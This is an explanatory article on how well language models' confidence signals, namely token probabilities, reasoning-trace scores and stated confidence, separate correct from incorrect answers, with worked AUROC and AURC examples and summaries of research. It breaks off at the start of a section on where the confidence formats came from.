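# How well language models' own confidence signals separate correct from incorrect answers

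## What does it mean for a confidence signal to tell right answers from wrong ones?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When it answers questions, its wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones, so readers can't easily tell from the prose which to trust. Researchers have therefore looked for confidence signals, which are numbers that come from the model itself and tend to be higher when the answer is right.

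Confidence signals are most useful where people can check only some of a model's answers. Suppose a publisher uses a model to answer 10,000 readers' questions, 8,000 of the answers are right, and the editors have time to check 2,000. If they pick at random, they will find about 400 of the 2,000 wrong answers, and 20% of the unchecked answers will still be wrong. If a signal ranked every wrong answer below every right one, checking the 2,000 lowest-ranked answers would catch all the errors. Using a signal this way is usually called selective prediction. The system accepts answers whose signal clears a threshold and passes the rest to a person. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is motivated by uses in finance, health care and law, where a mistake is far worse than handing the case over.

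### Where the signals come from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The number $T$ is the temperature, which is chosen by whoever runs the model. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 at a temperature of 0.5, and 0.67 and 0.33 at a temperature of 2. At a temperature of 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token. Above 0, the same question can get a different answer on each run.

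Developers train a reasoning model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. The answer may be a single number after several thousand tokens of reasoning, which complicates any confidence signal that depends on the text the model wrote.

Three signals recur in the research. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigned to the exact text it wrote, often normalised for length. Stated confidence is what the model writes, as a number or in words, when someone asks how sure it is. Agreement is the share of repeated samples that end in the same final answer. Judging any of these signals also requires a correctness label, which marks each answer right or wrong and comes from an answer key, a test suite, a person or another model. Errors in the labels can distort a comparison between signals.

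### Ranking and calibration

Suppose a model gives 70% confidence to every answer, and 70% of its answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, because its stated confidence matches its accuracy. But these numbers can't help the publisher's editors decide which 2,000 answers to open, because every answer has the same one.

A model might get six out of ten answers right, with 99% confidence in each right answer and 91% in each wrong one. Its average confidence is about 96% but its accuracy is 60%, so it is very poorly calibrated. However, a threshold at 95% separates all its right answers from its wrong ones, so its confidence signal has perfect discrimination, which is the ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

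The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The model that always outputs 70% has a perfect calibration error of 0, while the perfectly ordered model has a very poor one of about 0.36. Luo and colleagues conclude that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for selective prediction. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested 80 models on a hard multiple-choice benchmark and found that good calibration did not reliably come with good ranking.

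Confidence numbers that are too high are easier to fix than numbers that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. Given some labelled answers, anyone can map the high numbers onto lower ones, and the ranking stays the same as long as the mapping keeps the order. No such mapping can help the model that always outputs 70% separate its answers, because equal numbers stay equal. In *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) made the same distinction. They thought calibration already had many effective solutions and treated ranking as the core problem.

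### AUROC

Take ten answers and arrange them in falling order of confidence, writing C for a correct answer and W for a wrong one:

C C C W C C W C W W

Six are right and four are wrong, which makes 24 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The standard measure of discrimination, AUROC, is the share of those pairs in which the right answer has the higher score. Three right answers stand above the first W, five above the next, and all six above each of the last two. That is 20 pairs out of 24, or 0.83. In symbols, with scores $s$, $n_C$ correct answers and $n_W$ wrong ones:

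$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_C\,n_W}\sum_{i \in C}\sum_{j \in W}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr)$$

Giving half a point for equal scores is the classical convention, which *Recoverability Is a Subspace Property* (2026) traces to Hanley and McNeil in 1982. AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of right answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold falls, and the area under it equals the share of correctly ordered pairs. In the example, four pairs are in the wrong order, so four swaps of neighbouring answers would put every right answer above every wrong one.

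An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance, and anything below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get higher confidence than right ones. In *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, Cacioli (2026) gave 20 models 524 questions each and asked them, for every answer, whether to keep or withdraw it and whether to bet on it. The two replies together give a four-level confidence score. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 85.3% of the questions right but scored an AUROC of 0.031, so its replies tracked correctness in reverse. It kept 18.1% of its answers, and only about a quarter of those were right, while 98.6% of the answers it withdrew were right.

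### Coverage, selective risk and AURC

AUROC describes a whole ranking. The editors need to know what happens at the threshold they choose. Let $e_i$ be 1 if answer $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold $\tau$, coverage is the share of answers accepted without review, and selective risk is the error rate among those accepted:

$$\text{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau] \qquad\qquad \text{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[s_i \ge \tau]}$$

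For the ten answers, accepting one more each time:

| Answers accepted | Newest answer | Coverage | Errors so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | C | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | C | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | W | 40% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | C | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | C | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 7 | W | 70% | 2 | 29% |
| 8 | C | 80% | 2 | 25% |
| 9 | W | 90% | 3 | 33% |
| 10 | W | 100% | 4 | 40% |

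The error rate is 40% without the signal and 20% when only the more confident half of the answers is accepted. The curve is uneven and can fall as coverage grows. Going from four accepted answers to six lowers the error rate from 25% to 17%, because both added answers are right. Someone who can tolerate at most 20% errors should therefore accept six answers rather than stop at three.

To reduce the curve to one number, Geifman and colleagues took the area under it, the AURC. With no ties in the scores, this is the average of the selective risks in the last column:

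$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the error rate among the $k$ most confident answers. The ten answers give 0.189, and lower is better.

The number means little without its limits. A random order has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, here 0.4. The best possible order puts all six right answers first, and it still has an AURC above zero, because anyone who accepts more than six answers must accept some wrong ones. If $r$ is the overall error rate, the best order gives

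$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{rN}\frac{i}{N(1-r)+i} \;\approx\; r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

For the ten answers, the exact sum is 0.113. The approximation gives 0.094, which is inaccurate because the list is so short; on 10,000 images, Geifman and colleagues found the two within 0.00002 of each other. Subtracting the exact best value from the actual AURC gives the excess AURC, 0.076, which is the part due to the ranking.

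This subtraction only partly allows the comparisons across problems that Geifman and colleagues hoped for. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) points out that excess AURC remains highly sensitive to the overall error rate, and proposes dividing it by the excess AURC of a random order. The result is 0 for the best order and 1 for a random one. For the ten answers, it is $0.076/(0.4-0.113)$, or about 0.26.

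### Ties

Suppose that instead of giving every answer its own score, the model attaches 95% to each of the first eight answers and 80% to each of the last two. The order has not changed, but the scores no longer show it within each group. Of the 24 pairs, 12 match one of the six right answers with one of the two wrong answers that also scored 95%. These are ties and count for half a point each. The other 12 match a right answer with one of the two wrong answers at 80%, and count for a full point each. AUROC is therefore 18/24, or 0.75.

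That loss is modest on paper but larger in practice. A threshold between 80% and 95% sends two answers to review. A threshold above 95% sends all ten, and one at 80% or lower sends none. No threshold sends five, so an editor with time for five can check the two at 80% but has to pick the other three at random from the eight at 95%, because the signal doesn't distinguish among them.

*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun, Sun and Geng, 2026) examined 25 combinations of model and dataset in which the model had to give a yes-or-no verdict. In the median combination, the model's stated confidence took only six distinct values, and 58% of cases shared the most common value. The scores still often ranked cases well. Recalibration can't add distinct values, because a score with six values has at most six after any remapping.

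The other signals also produce ties. Agreement among five samples can only change in steps of one fifth. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread after grouping those with the same meaning, is exactly zero whenever all the samples agree. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found that many of a small Qwen model's answers to trivia questions, both right and wrong, had zero semantic entropy. Sequence probability rarely produces exact ties, but its values can be very close together. In the two models where Sun and colleagues could read token probabilities, between 65% and 94% of cases had a confidence above 0.99, and rounding to four decimals turned many of them into ties.

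A coarse confidence scale can also make a model look worse at ranking its answers than a finer one might. Among the 14 models whose confidence Cacioli judged valid, those that kept nearly all their answers tended to have lower AUROCs (a rank correlation of −0.80). Cacioli interprets this as a ceiling effect of the four-level scale, since there is little left to rank when almost every answer gets the top level.

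### What happens between two thresholds

When scores tie, whoever computes AURC has to choose how to draw part of the curve, and the area depends on that choice. The eight-and-two scores give only two points on the curve, a risk of 25% at 80% coverage and a risk of 40% at full coverage.

Stepwise interpolation assumes that an operator must accept all the answers in a tied block or none of them. Every coverage up to 80% then has a risk of 25%, and every coverage above that has a risk of 40%. Linear interpolation joins the known points with straight lines. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, uses a third convention, the expected risk after shuffling the tied answers at random. An operator can achieve that risk, on average, by choosing answers at random within the block.

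| Convention | AURC of the eight-and-two scores |
|---|---|
| Stepwise, whole blocks | 0.280 |
| Random order within each block | 0.273 |
| Straight lines, risk held at 25% below 80% coverage | 0.265 |
| Straight lines, starting from zero risk at zero coverage | 0.165 |

The top three rows hardly differ. The last row misleadingly gives the coarse scores a better AURC than the 0.189 of the untied scores they came from, because it assumes a stretch of low-risk answers that no threshold can pick out. Starting the curve at the lowest reachable coverage causes a related problem, because the missing stretch adds nothing to the area. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) uses linear integration between operating points, which is harmless when the points are close together but risky when there are only two or three. The rules also disagree on short lists without ties. Straight lines through the ten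 untied points give 0.169, while the plain average gives 0.189.

Such details can determine which signal scores better. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) repeated an earlier experiment that stopped a model at each step of its reasoning, sampled five quick completions and measured how much their final answers varied. Cochran compared the variation at the last step with a yes-or-no flag for whether the variation had fallen at every step. The last-step variation had the better AUROC in all eight combinations of model and benchmark. It had the better area under the risk-coverage curve in six or seven, depending on the range of coverage used, which the original study had not stated.

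### Why the same AUROC can mean different risks

AUROC does not depend on the proportion of answers that are right, but selective risk, the error rate among accepted answers, depends heavily on it. Suppose a signal has two levels and marks 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones "high". Its AUROC is 0.80 whatever the model's accuracy. If the model is right 90% of the time, right answers marked "high" make up 72% of all answers and wrong ones marked "high" make up 2%, so accepting only "high" answers gives a selective risk of 2.7%. If the model is right half the time, those shares are 40% and 10%, and the selective risk is 20%.

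Cacioli's results include a real pair of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 3 12B had almost the same AUROC (0.617 and 0.615), but their accuracies were 93.7% and 85.7%, and their selective risks at half coverage were 3.1% and 9.9%. Gemini 3 Flash was more accurate overall than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (95.0% against 92.7%), but its confidence barely separated its right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.539 against Sonnet's 0.717. At half coverage, Sonnet was more accurate (97.7% against 94.6%). With only four confidence levels, the cut at half coverage probably falls inside a group of tied answers, so the half-coverage figures depend somewhat on how the software ordered the ties.

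Lowering accuracy can even raise AUROC. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation*, showed this with an image classifier and 10,000 test images. They relabelled the 300 correct predictions with the lowest confidence as errors and changed nothing else. The altered classifier is no better than the original at any threshold. Accuracy fell from 95.3% to 92.3%, and AURC worsened from 0.438% to 0.605%. Yet AUROC improved from 0.937 to 0.981, because the new errors already ranked near the bottom by confidence and were easy to separate from the remaining correct predictions. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, likewise warn that a method that damages the classifier may add easily detected failures to its own test and score better as a result.

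The difficulty mostly disappears when the signals being compared score the same answers from the same model. Ding and colleagues proved that, at equal accuracy, one signal's ROC curve lies above another's everywhere if and only if its risk-coverage curve is better everywhere. But the curves often cross, and then two signals with equal accuracy and equal AUROC can still have different risk-coverage curves.

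### The confident end of the curve

Here are three orders of six right and four wrong answers. All have an AUROC of 20/24.

| Order | Risk at 30% coverage | Risk at 50% | Risk at 80% | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C W W W W C | 0% | 0% | 37.5% | 0.167 |
| C C C W C C W C W W | 0% | 20% | 25% | 0.189 |
| C C W C C C C W W W | 33% | 20% | 25% | 0.208 |

The bottom row works very badly for a clinic that accepts only the most confident third of the answers, while the other two rows work fine. The top row has the best AURC, but it is the worst of the three for the publisher, whose editors check a fifth of the answers and let the rest through.

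AURC prefers the top row because it counts errors by position. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, rewrote it as a weighted error rate. Number the answers from the least confident upwards, and let $r_i$ be the place of answer $i$ in that list. Then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_i\,e_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r_i}\frac{1}{N-j+1}$$

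The weights average 1. Among ten answers, an error in the least confident answer has a weight of 0.1 and an error in the most confident has a weight of 2.93, about 29 times as much. On a large dataset, the weight approaches $-\ln(1-G)$, where $G$ is the share of answers with lower or equal confidence, and it grows without limit as $G$ approaches 1. Errors at the top weigh more because they stay among the accepted answers at every threshold, and when the threshold is strict, few other answers are accepted, so each error raises the error rate more.

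Researchers disagree about whether that weighting is right. Luo and colleagues consider it sensible because confident answers are the most likely to go out unchecked. Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the primary measure in 2022, but three of them (Jaeger, Lüth and Bungert) later co-wrote *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024), in which they argue that AURC gives confident errors far too much weight. In one of their image experiments, a method with higher accuracy and better ranking scored worse on AURC because of a few of its 446 errors, and the images behind those few were ambiguous or mislabeled. A measure that gives the most confident answers this much weight also depends on the quality of their labels.

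Their alternative averages, over all thresholds, the share of *all* answers that are both wrong and accepted. It follows directly from AUROC and the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

All three orders in the table score 0.12. Scoring them equally is fair for a benchmark that isn't tied to a particular threshold, but it doesn't help the clinic or the publisher. The selective risk at the coverage they intend to use is more useful to them, and several studies now report it beside the area.

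The average can mislead badly for uses that require a low error rate. Phillips and colleagues tested signals based on sequence probability and semantic entropy on biomedical questions, using Ministral 8B, a small open model. They wanted an error rate among accepted answers (the selective risk) of at most 15%. The signals did not achieve this at any useful coverage, because too many of the most confident answers were wrong, and raising the threshold further did not remove them. When the researchers tuned a threshold on separate data to meet a strict target, the error rate on the test questions stayed well above that target. There is also less evidence about the most confident answers, because there are few of them. In a test of 524 questions, the top tenth holds 52 answers, and one error among them changes the selective risk by about two percentage points.

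## What does the probability of the written answer reveal?

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so the raw material for a confidence signal exists as soon as the answer is complete. The product of these probabilities is the sequence probability. For a question $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1,\dots,y_L$,

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{L}p_t,\qquad p_t=P(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

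Each factor is a token's probability given the earlier tokens, so the product is the chance that the model, sampling at a temperature of 1, writes this text in reply to this question. A product of hundreds of numbers below 1 becomes too small to store accurately, so software usually adds the logarithms instead, which keeps the answers in the same order.

### Product, average and weakest token

Four tokens at 0.9 each give a sequence probability of 0.66, and twenty give 0.12. The model was equally sure of every token, yet the longer answer looks far less trustworthy. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which replaces the product with the geometric mean:

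$$\bar{P}(y\mid x)=\Bigl(\prod_{t=1}^{L}p_t\Bigr)^{1/L}=\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p_t\Bigr)$$

Both answers now score 0.9. Many papers use the inverse of this score, called perplexity, which is 1.11 here. Perplexity ranks answers the same way, but lower values mean higher confidence.

An average can hide one low-probability token. An answer with nineteen tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.93, still above 0.9. But if the 0.3 token is the year in a sentence about when a treaty was signed, the answer's correctness depends on it. The minimum token probability, $\min_t p_t$, is 0.3, so ranking by it puts this answer last.

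Entropy also takes in the tokens that the model could have written but didn't. At position $t$ it is

$$H_t=-\sum_{v}P_t(v)\log P_t(v)$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when one token has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out. Mean token entropy averages $H_t$ over the answer, and a variant averages it over only the few most uncertain tokens. The table assumes that each token at 0.9 or 0.99 had a single rival, and that the token at 0.3 had seven rivals at 0.1 each.

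| Score | Four tokens at 0.9 | Twenty tokens at 0.9 | Nineteen at 0.99, one at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Mean token entropy (lower is surer) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Entropy of the two most uncertain tokens | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.01 |

The product of the token probabilities reflects doubt that accumulates over many tokens, but it also penalises long answers that are sound. The geometric mean and mean entropy reflect general hesitancy but can miss a single wrong name or digit. The minimum detects a doubtful digit, but it can fall just as low when the model is choosing between "began" and "started", and it gives the same score to an answer with one token at 0.3 as to an answer with ten. Averaging over a few of the lowest-confidence tokens is a compromise. *Filtered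 Reasoning Score* (2026) averages the probabilities of the lowest tenth of the tokens, because most tokens in a long solution are generic and provide little information about its quality.

Entropy doesn't depend on which token the software drew, so it can miss an unlikely choice. If two candidates have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 and sampling picks the unlikely one, the entropy is still only 0.06, while the minimum token probability falls to 0.01. No score in the table can detect an error if the model gave every token in it a high probability.

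The choice between these scores can matter a lot. In *Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), the geometric mean had an AUROC of 0.580 on Python programs written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the minimum had an AUROC of 0.762.

### Should the score depend on length?

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that normalising by length assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. That is sometimes roughly true, but it is doubtful for trivia questions, where the reference answer is usually a word or two and a long reply is less likely to match it. They also note that the geometric mean has little theoretical justification, despite its practical successes.

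In mathematics, a solution's length can be useful evidence of whether it is correct. *TokUR* (2025) compared log-likelihood with and without length normalisation on three sets of problems, and normalising consistently lowered the AUROC. Ranking the solutions from shortest to longest, without using probabilities, was competitive. The raw product of token probabilities benefits from this pattern because it favours short solutions.

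Length normalisation can also raise the score of a padded answer. Suppose a model answers "Paris" with a probability of 0.6. If it adds a phrase of five tokens at 0.99 each, the sequence probability falls to 0.57, but the geometric mean rises to 0.91, even though the model is no surer of the city. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) also warns that length normalisation can replace one bias with another.

### Wording and truth

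Two faults remain whichever formula is used. One is that a model divides its probability among different wordings of the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the capital of France:

| Case | Probability 0.5 | Probability 0.4 | Probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real doubt | Paris | Rome | London |
| Doubt about wording | Paris | It's Paris | London |

The answer "Paris" has a sequence probability of 0.5 in both cases. In the second case, though, the model assigns a total probability of 0.9 to answers that mean Paris, so the uncertainty is mainly about phrasing. Telling the two cases apart requires sampling more answers and grouping those that mean the same.

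The other, more basic fault is that sequence probability measures how expected a text is, and a false statement can be highly expected. A misconception that is common in the training data may get a higher probability than an obscure fact, and a correct answer in unusual words may get a low probability. Asking the model afterwards whether its answer is true gives a different signal, P(True), but the same model computes that probability too.

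### A defence of the single most likely answer

Researchers long treated sequence probability as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, give it a theoretical basis. They start from proper scoring rules, which grade probabilistic forecasts so that a forecaster can't expect to score better by misreporting its probabilities. A model's uncertainty can then be defined as the penalty it should expect for its own output.

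The result depends on the rule. With the logarithmic rule, the penalty for an output $y'$ is $-\log P(y'\mid x)$, and its average over all possible outputs is the entropy of the answer distribution. Nobody can list all those outputs, so researchers estimate the entropy from a handful of samples. With the zero-one rule, the penalty is 0 if the output is the single most likely sequence $y^{*}$ and 1 otherwise, so the average penalty is simply

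$$1-P(y^{*}\mid x)$$

This measure requires only one sequence, the most likely one. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, usually comes close to that sequence but can miss it. For example, if the first token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has 0.5, the greedy answer has a probability of 0.30. A first token at 0.4 followed by a continuation at 0.9 would have reached 0.36. Aichberger and colleagues accept this approximation and leave out length normalisation because the derivation gives no reason for it.

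The tests of the score covered trivia, elementary mathematics and questions from Google searches, with six models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The score had an average AUROC of 0.721 using one greedy answer, against 0.707 for the best of five entropy measures that each used ten samples. The advantage is small, but generating one answer takes much less computation than generating ten. The ranking was clearly worse when the score used a randomly sampled answer instead of the greedy one, as the theory would suggest.

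The average combines short phrases, where the AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84, with full sentences, where it was only between 0.56 and 0.65 and a few factual tokens sit among many tokens of phrasing. The theory doesn't remove the wording problem either, because the zero-one rule counts "It's Paris" as a miss when the most likely sequence is "Paris". A version based on meanings needs several samples, so it takes more computation than scoring a single sequence. The single-sequence score also leaves out the part of the derivation that covers what the model doesn't know because its training data were limited, so it can't rule out that the model is confident in a false answer.

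For short factual answers, sequence probability is a strong signal given how little compute it needs. It requires one generation, and Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, describe the extra work as negligible. It also rarely produces tied scores. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Hobelsberger and colleagues measured AUROCs from 0.673 on yes-or-no questions to 0.841 on trivia.

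### After a chain of thought

When a model reasons before it answers, the probability of the final answer takes on a different meaning. If the reasoning ends with "so the total is 42", the model will almost surely write 42 as its answer, whether or not the arithmetic was right. Writing $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer,

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to 42 in six runs out of ten and to 48 in the other four, and in each run the model then writes the answer it reached with a probability of 0.99. Its overall probability of answering 42 is about 0.6, but the written answer has a probability of 0.99 in every run, whether it is 42 or 48. The 0.99 leaves out the uncertainty about which line of reasoning the model will produce.

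Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model on the academic benchmark MMLU, a chain of thought raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4% and cut the entropy over the answer options by 87%, but the AUROC of the answer probabilities fell from 0.718 to 0.642. Some of that fall may have occurred because reasoning corrected the mistakes that were easiest to detect and left the harder ones.

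An experiment by Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, avoids this problem by holding the answers fixed. They worked with models that take images as well as text, and measured ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0 for a random one. They took 3,900 cases in which a Qwen model's reasoning mentioned its eventual answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer:

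| Condition | Prediction rejection ratio of sequence probability |
|---|---|
| Model answers without reasoning | 0.498 |
| Reasoning left intact | 0.141 |
| Random reasoning tokens masked | 0.210 |
| Mentions of the answer masked | 0.475 |

Hiding the model's earlier statement of the answer restored most of the lost ranking ability, while hiding an equal number of random tokens did not. This is good evidence that the earlier statement inflates the probability. The test was harder to interpret on visual mathematics problems, where hiding random tokens did substantial damage by itself. The size of the effect also varies. For a Qwen model trained to reason, the ratio was 0.011 on those mathematics problems, which is practically random, but 0.357 on a set of expert-level questions.

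The final answer is often settled well before the reasoning stops. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked the probability of the eventual answer through each chain of thought and found that this probability usually jumped at a single sentence. The jump often came after 13% to 23% of the reasoning tokens in a Gemma 4 model, and after 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b.

The probability can therefore be measured before the reasoning ends. *Learning to Stop without Learning to Stop* (2026) interrupts the reasoning, prompts for an answer, and takes the geometric mean of that trial answer's token probabilities. High values were associated with correct trial answers, but even more strongly with trial answers that matched the final one, so the score partly measures whether the model has already reached its final answer. *STEP* (2026) applies the idea to questions with a fixed list of options and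 measures the probability of the chosen option after every step. This takes one short computation per step, and the model generates no extra text.

### Reading the whole trace

Another option is to score the reasoning itself. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use the $k$ most probable candidates at each position:

$$C_t=-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log P_t(j)$$

This measure rises with confidence despite its minus sign. When one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore very negative logarithms. With two candidates, a split of 0.99 and 0.01 gives 2.31, while an even split gives 0.69.

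The simplest trace score averages $C_t$ over every token. Fu and colleagues argue that a long confident stretch can hide a breakdown in the middle of the trace, so they also average over sliding windows of up to 2,048 tokens and score the trace by its lowest window or lowest tenth of windows. Another score uses only the end of the trace.

Whole-trace scores separate easy questions from hard ones better than they separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled many responses per question from five reasoning models, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Their best score was the average gap in log probability between the first and twentieth candidate tokens. When a model's success rate differed between two questions, this score was higher for the easier one 74% of the time, but it was higher for a right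 response than for a wrong response to the same question only 61.5% of the time. For the average log probability of the top token, the second figure was 52.8%, which is close to chance.

The publisher's editors would still find such a score useful because they have one answer to each question and want to know which questions probably went wrong. Someone choosing among several answers to one question would gain much less. A single pooled AUROC doesn't show this difference. It was 0.799 in these experiments because about 99% of the pairs of right and wrong responses came from different questions.

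Trace scores also reflect features of the text unrelated to correctness. Zhou and colleagues found that digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation get higher certainty than ordinary words, and that the later pieces of a word get higher certainty than the first. A solution with more formulas can therefore score higher without being any better.

Length is a further confounder, because a longer trace has more windows and its lowest one therefore tends to score lower even if the reasoning is no worse. Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, sampled 16 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems from a model with 1.5 billion parameters and tested the lowest-window score within each problem. Its AUROC was 0.585 on competition problems and 0.625 on grade-school ones, while ranking solutions from shortest to longest gave 0.715 and 0.636. After Mallappa removed the part of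 the score that length explained, its AUROC fell to 0.486 and 0.520, which is about chance. The study used one small model, and only 127 of the problems had both right and wrong answers, but any claim for a windowed score now needs a comparison with length alone.

Researchers disagree about whether to include the final answer in a trace score. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) leaves it out because its probability can be artificially high. But when Zhou and colleagues scored different parts of the trace separately, the answer tokens separated right from wrong responses best in four of the five models, with an average AUROC of 0.633. The two positions may be compatible, because once the top candidate's probability is close to 1, it hardly varies, but the gap between the top and twentieth candidates still can.

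### Access to token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its token probabilities, but users of a commercial model can read only what the provider's interface returns. Bouchard and colleagues computed token scores for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the Pro, Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.5, so probabilities were available for those five. All five are older models, so this doesn't establish what the interfaces to the newest ones return. Aichberger and colleagues write that commercial interfaces "typically" expose the probabilities, and Hobelsberger and colleagues say "often". Sun and colleagues could read them in only two of the models they tested.

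The scores also differ in how much access they need. Sequence probability, the geometric mean and the minimum require only the probability of each token the model wrote, while exact entropy requires the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. If an interface returns only the top few candidates, a user can rescale their probabilities to add up to 1 and compute an approximate entropy, as Bouchard and colleagues did. Trace scores also need token probabilities for the reasoning, so they can't be computed through an interface that returns probabilities only for the final answer.

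## What does the confidence a model states reveal?

When token probabilities are unavailable, users can still ask a model how confident it is, and the literature calls its answer verbalized confidence. Stating it usually takes only a few extra tokens. But the model produces the number as it produces any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so "95%" may not reflect the evidence behind the answer.

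### Six ways of asking

Researchers use six main formats to find out how sure a model is of its answer to a question, such as which city became Britain's first European City of Culture in 1990. Each format makes a different assumption about how the model's uncertainty affects its output.

| Format | Short example prompt | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Number with the answer | "Answer, then give your confidence from 0 to 100." | The evidence behind the answer also shapes the number |
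| Number in a second turn | After the answer: "How likely is that to be right?" | The model can assess an answer it has already written |
| Several guesses | "Give four guesses and a probability for each." | Listing rivals makes the model's doubt visible |
| Verbal scale | "Answer, then pick: almost certain, likely, even, unlikely." | The model uses each phrase for a steady level of accuracy |
| Hedging words | "Answer the question." A second model rates how sure the reply sounds. | Doubt appears in ordinary prose, and another model can read it |
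| P(True) | "Proposed answer: York. True or False?" | The model can judge an answer even if it could not produce the right one |

Asking for confidence in the same prompt as the question can change the answer, because the model reads the request before answering. Asking in a second turn avoids this. If the model gives several guesses with probabilities, the evaluator keeps the guess with the highest probability. If the model states its confidence in words, ranking answers requires only an order for the phrases, but measuring calibration requires a number for each phrase. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, took those numbers either from a survey of 123 people or from the measured accuracy of answers that received each phrase.

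A model's wording can express more doubt than its stated confidence score. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-14B's reasoning about the City of Culture question. The model wrote that it was not 100% sure, then answered York with a confidence of 85. The correct answer is Glasgow. A second model rating the hedged wording might have given a lower score. Tao and colleagues applied a format based on this idea to 80 models.

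P(True) differs from the other formats because the evaluator reads a probability instead of the model's written reply:

$$P(\text{True})=\frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"})+p(\text{"False"})}$$

This gives a continuous score but requires token probabilities. Without them, an evaluator can ask the same question many times and count the replies.

### Where the formats came from

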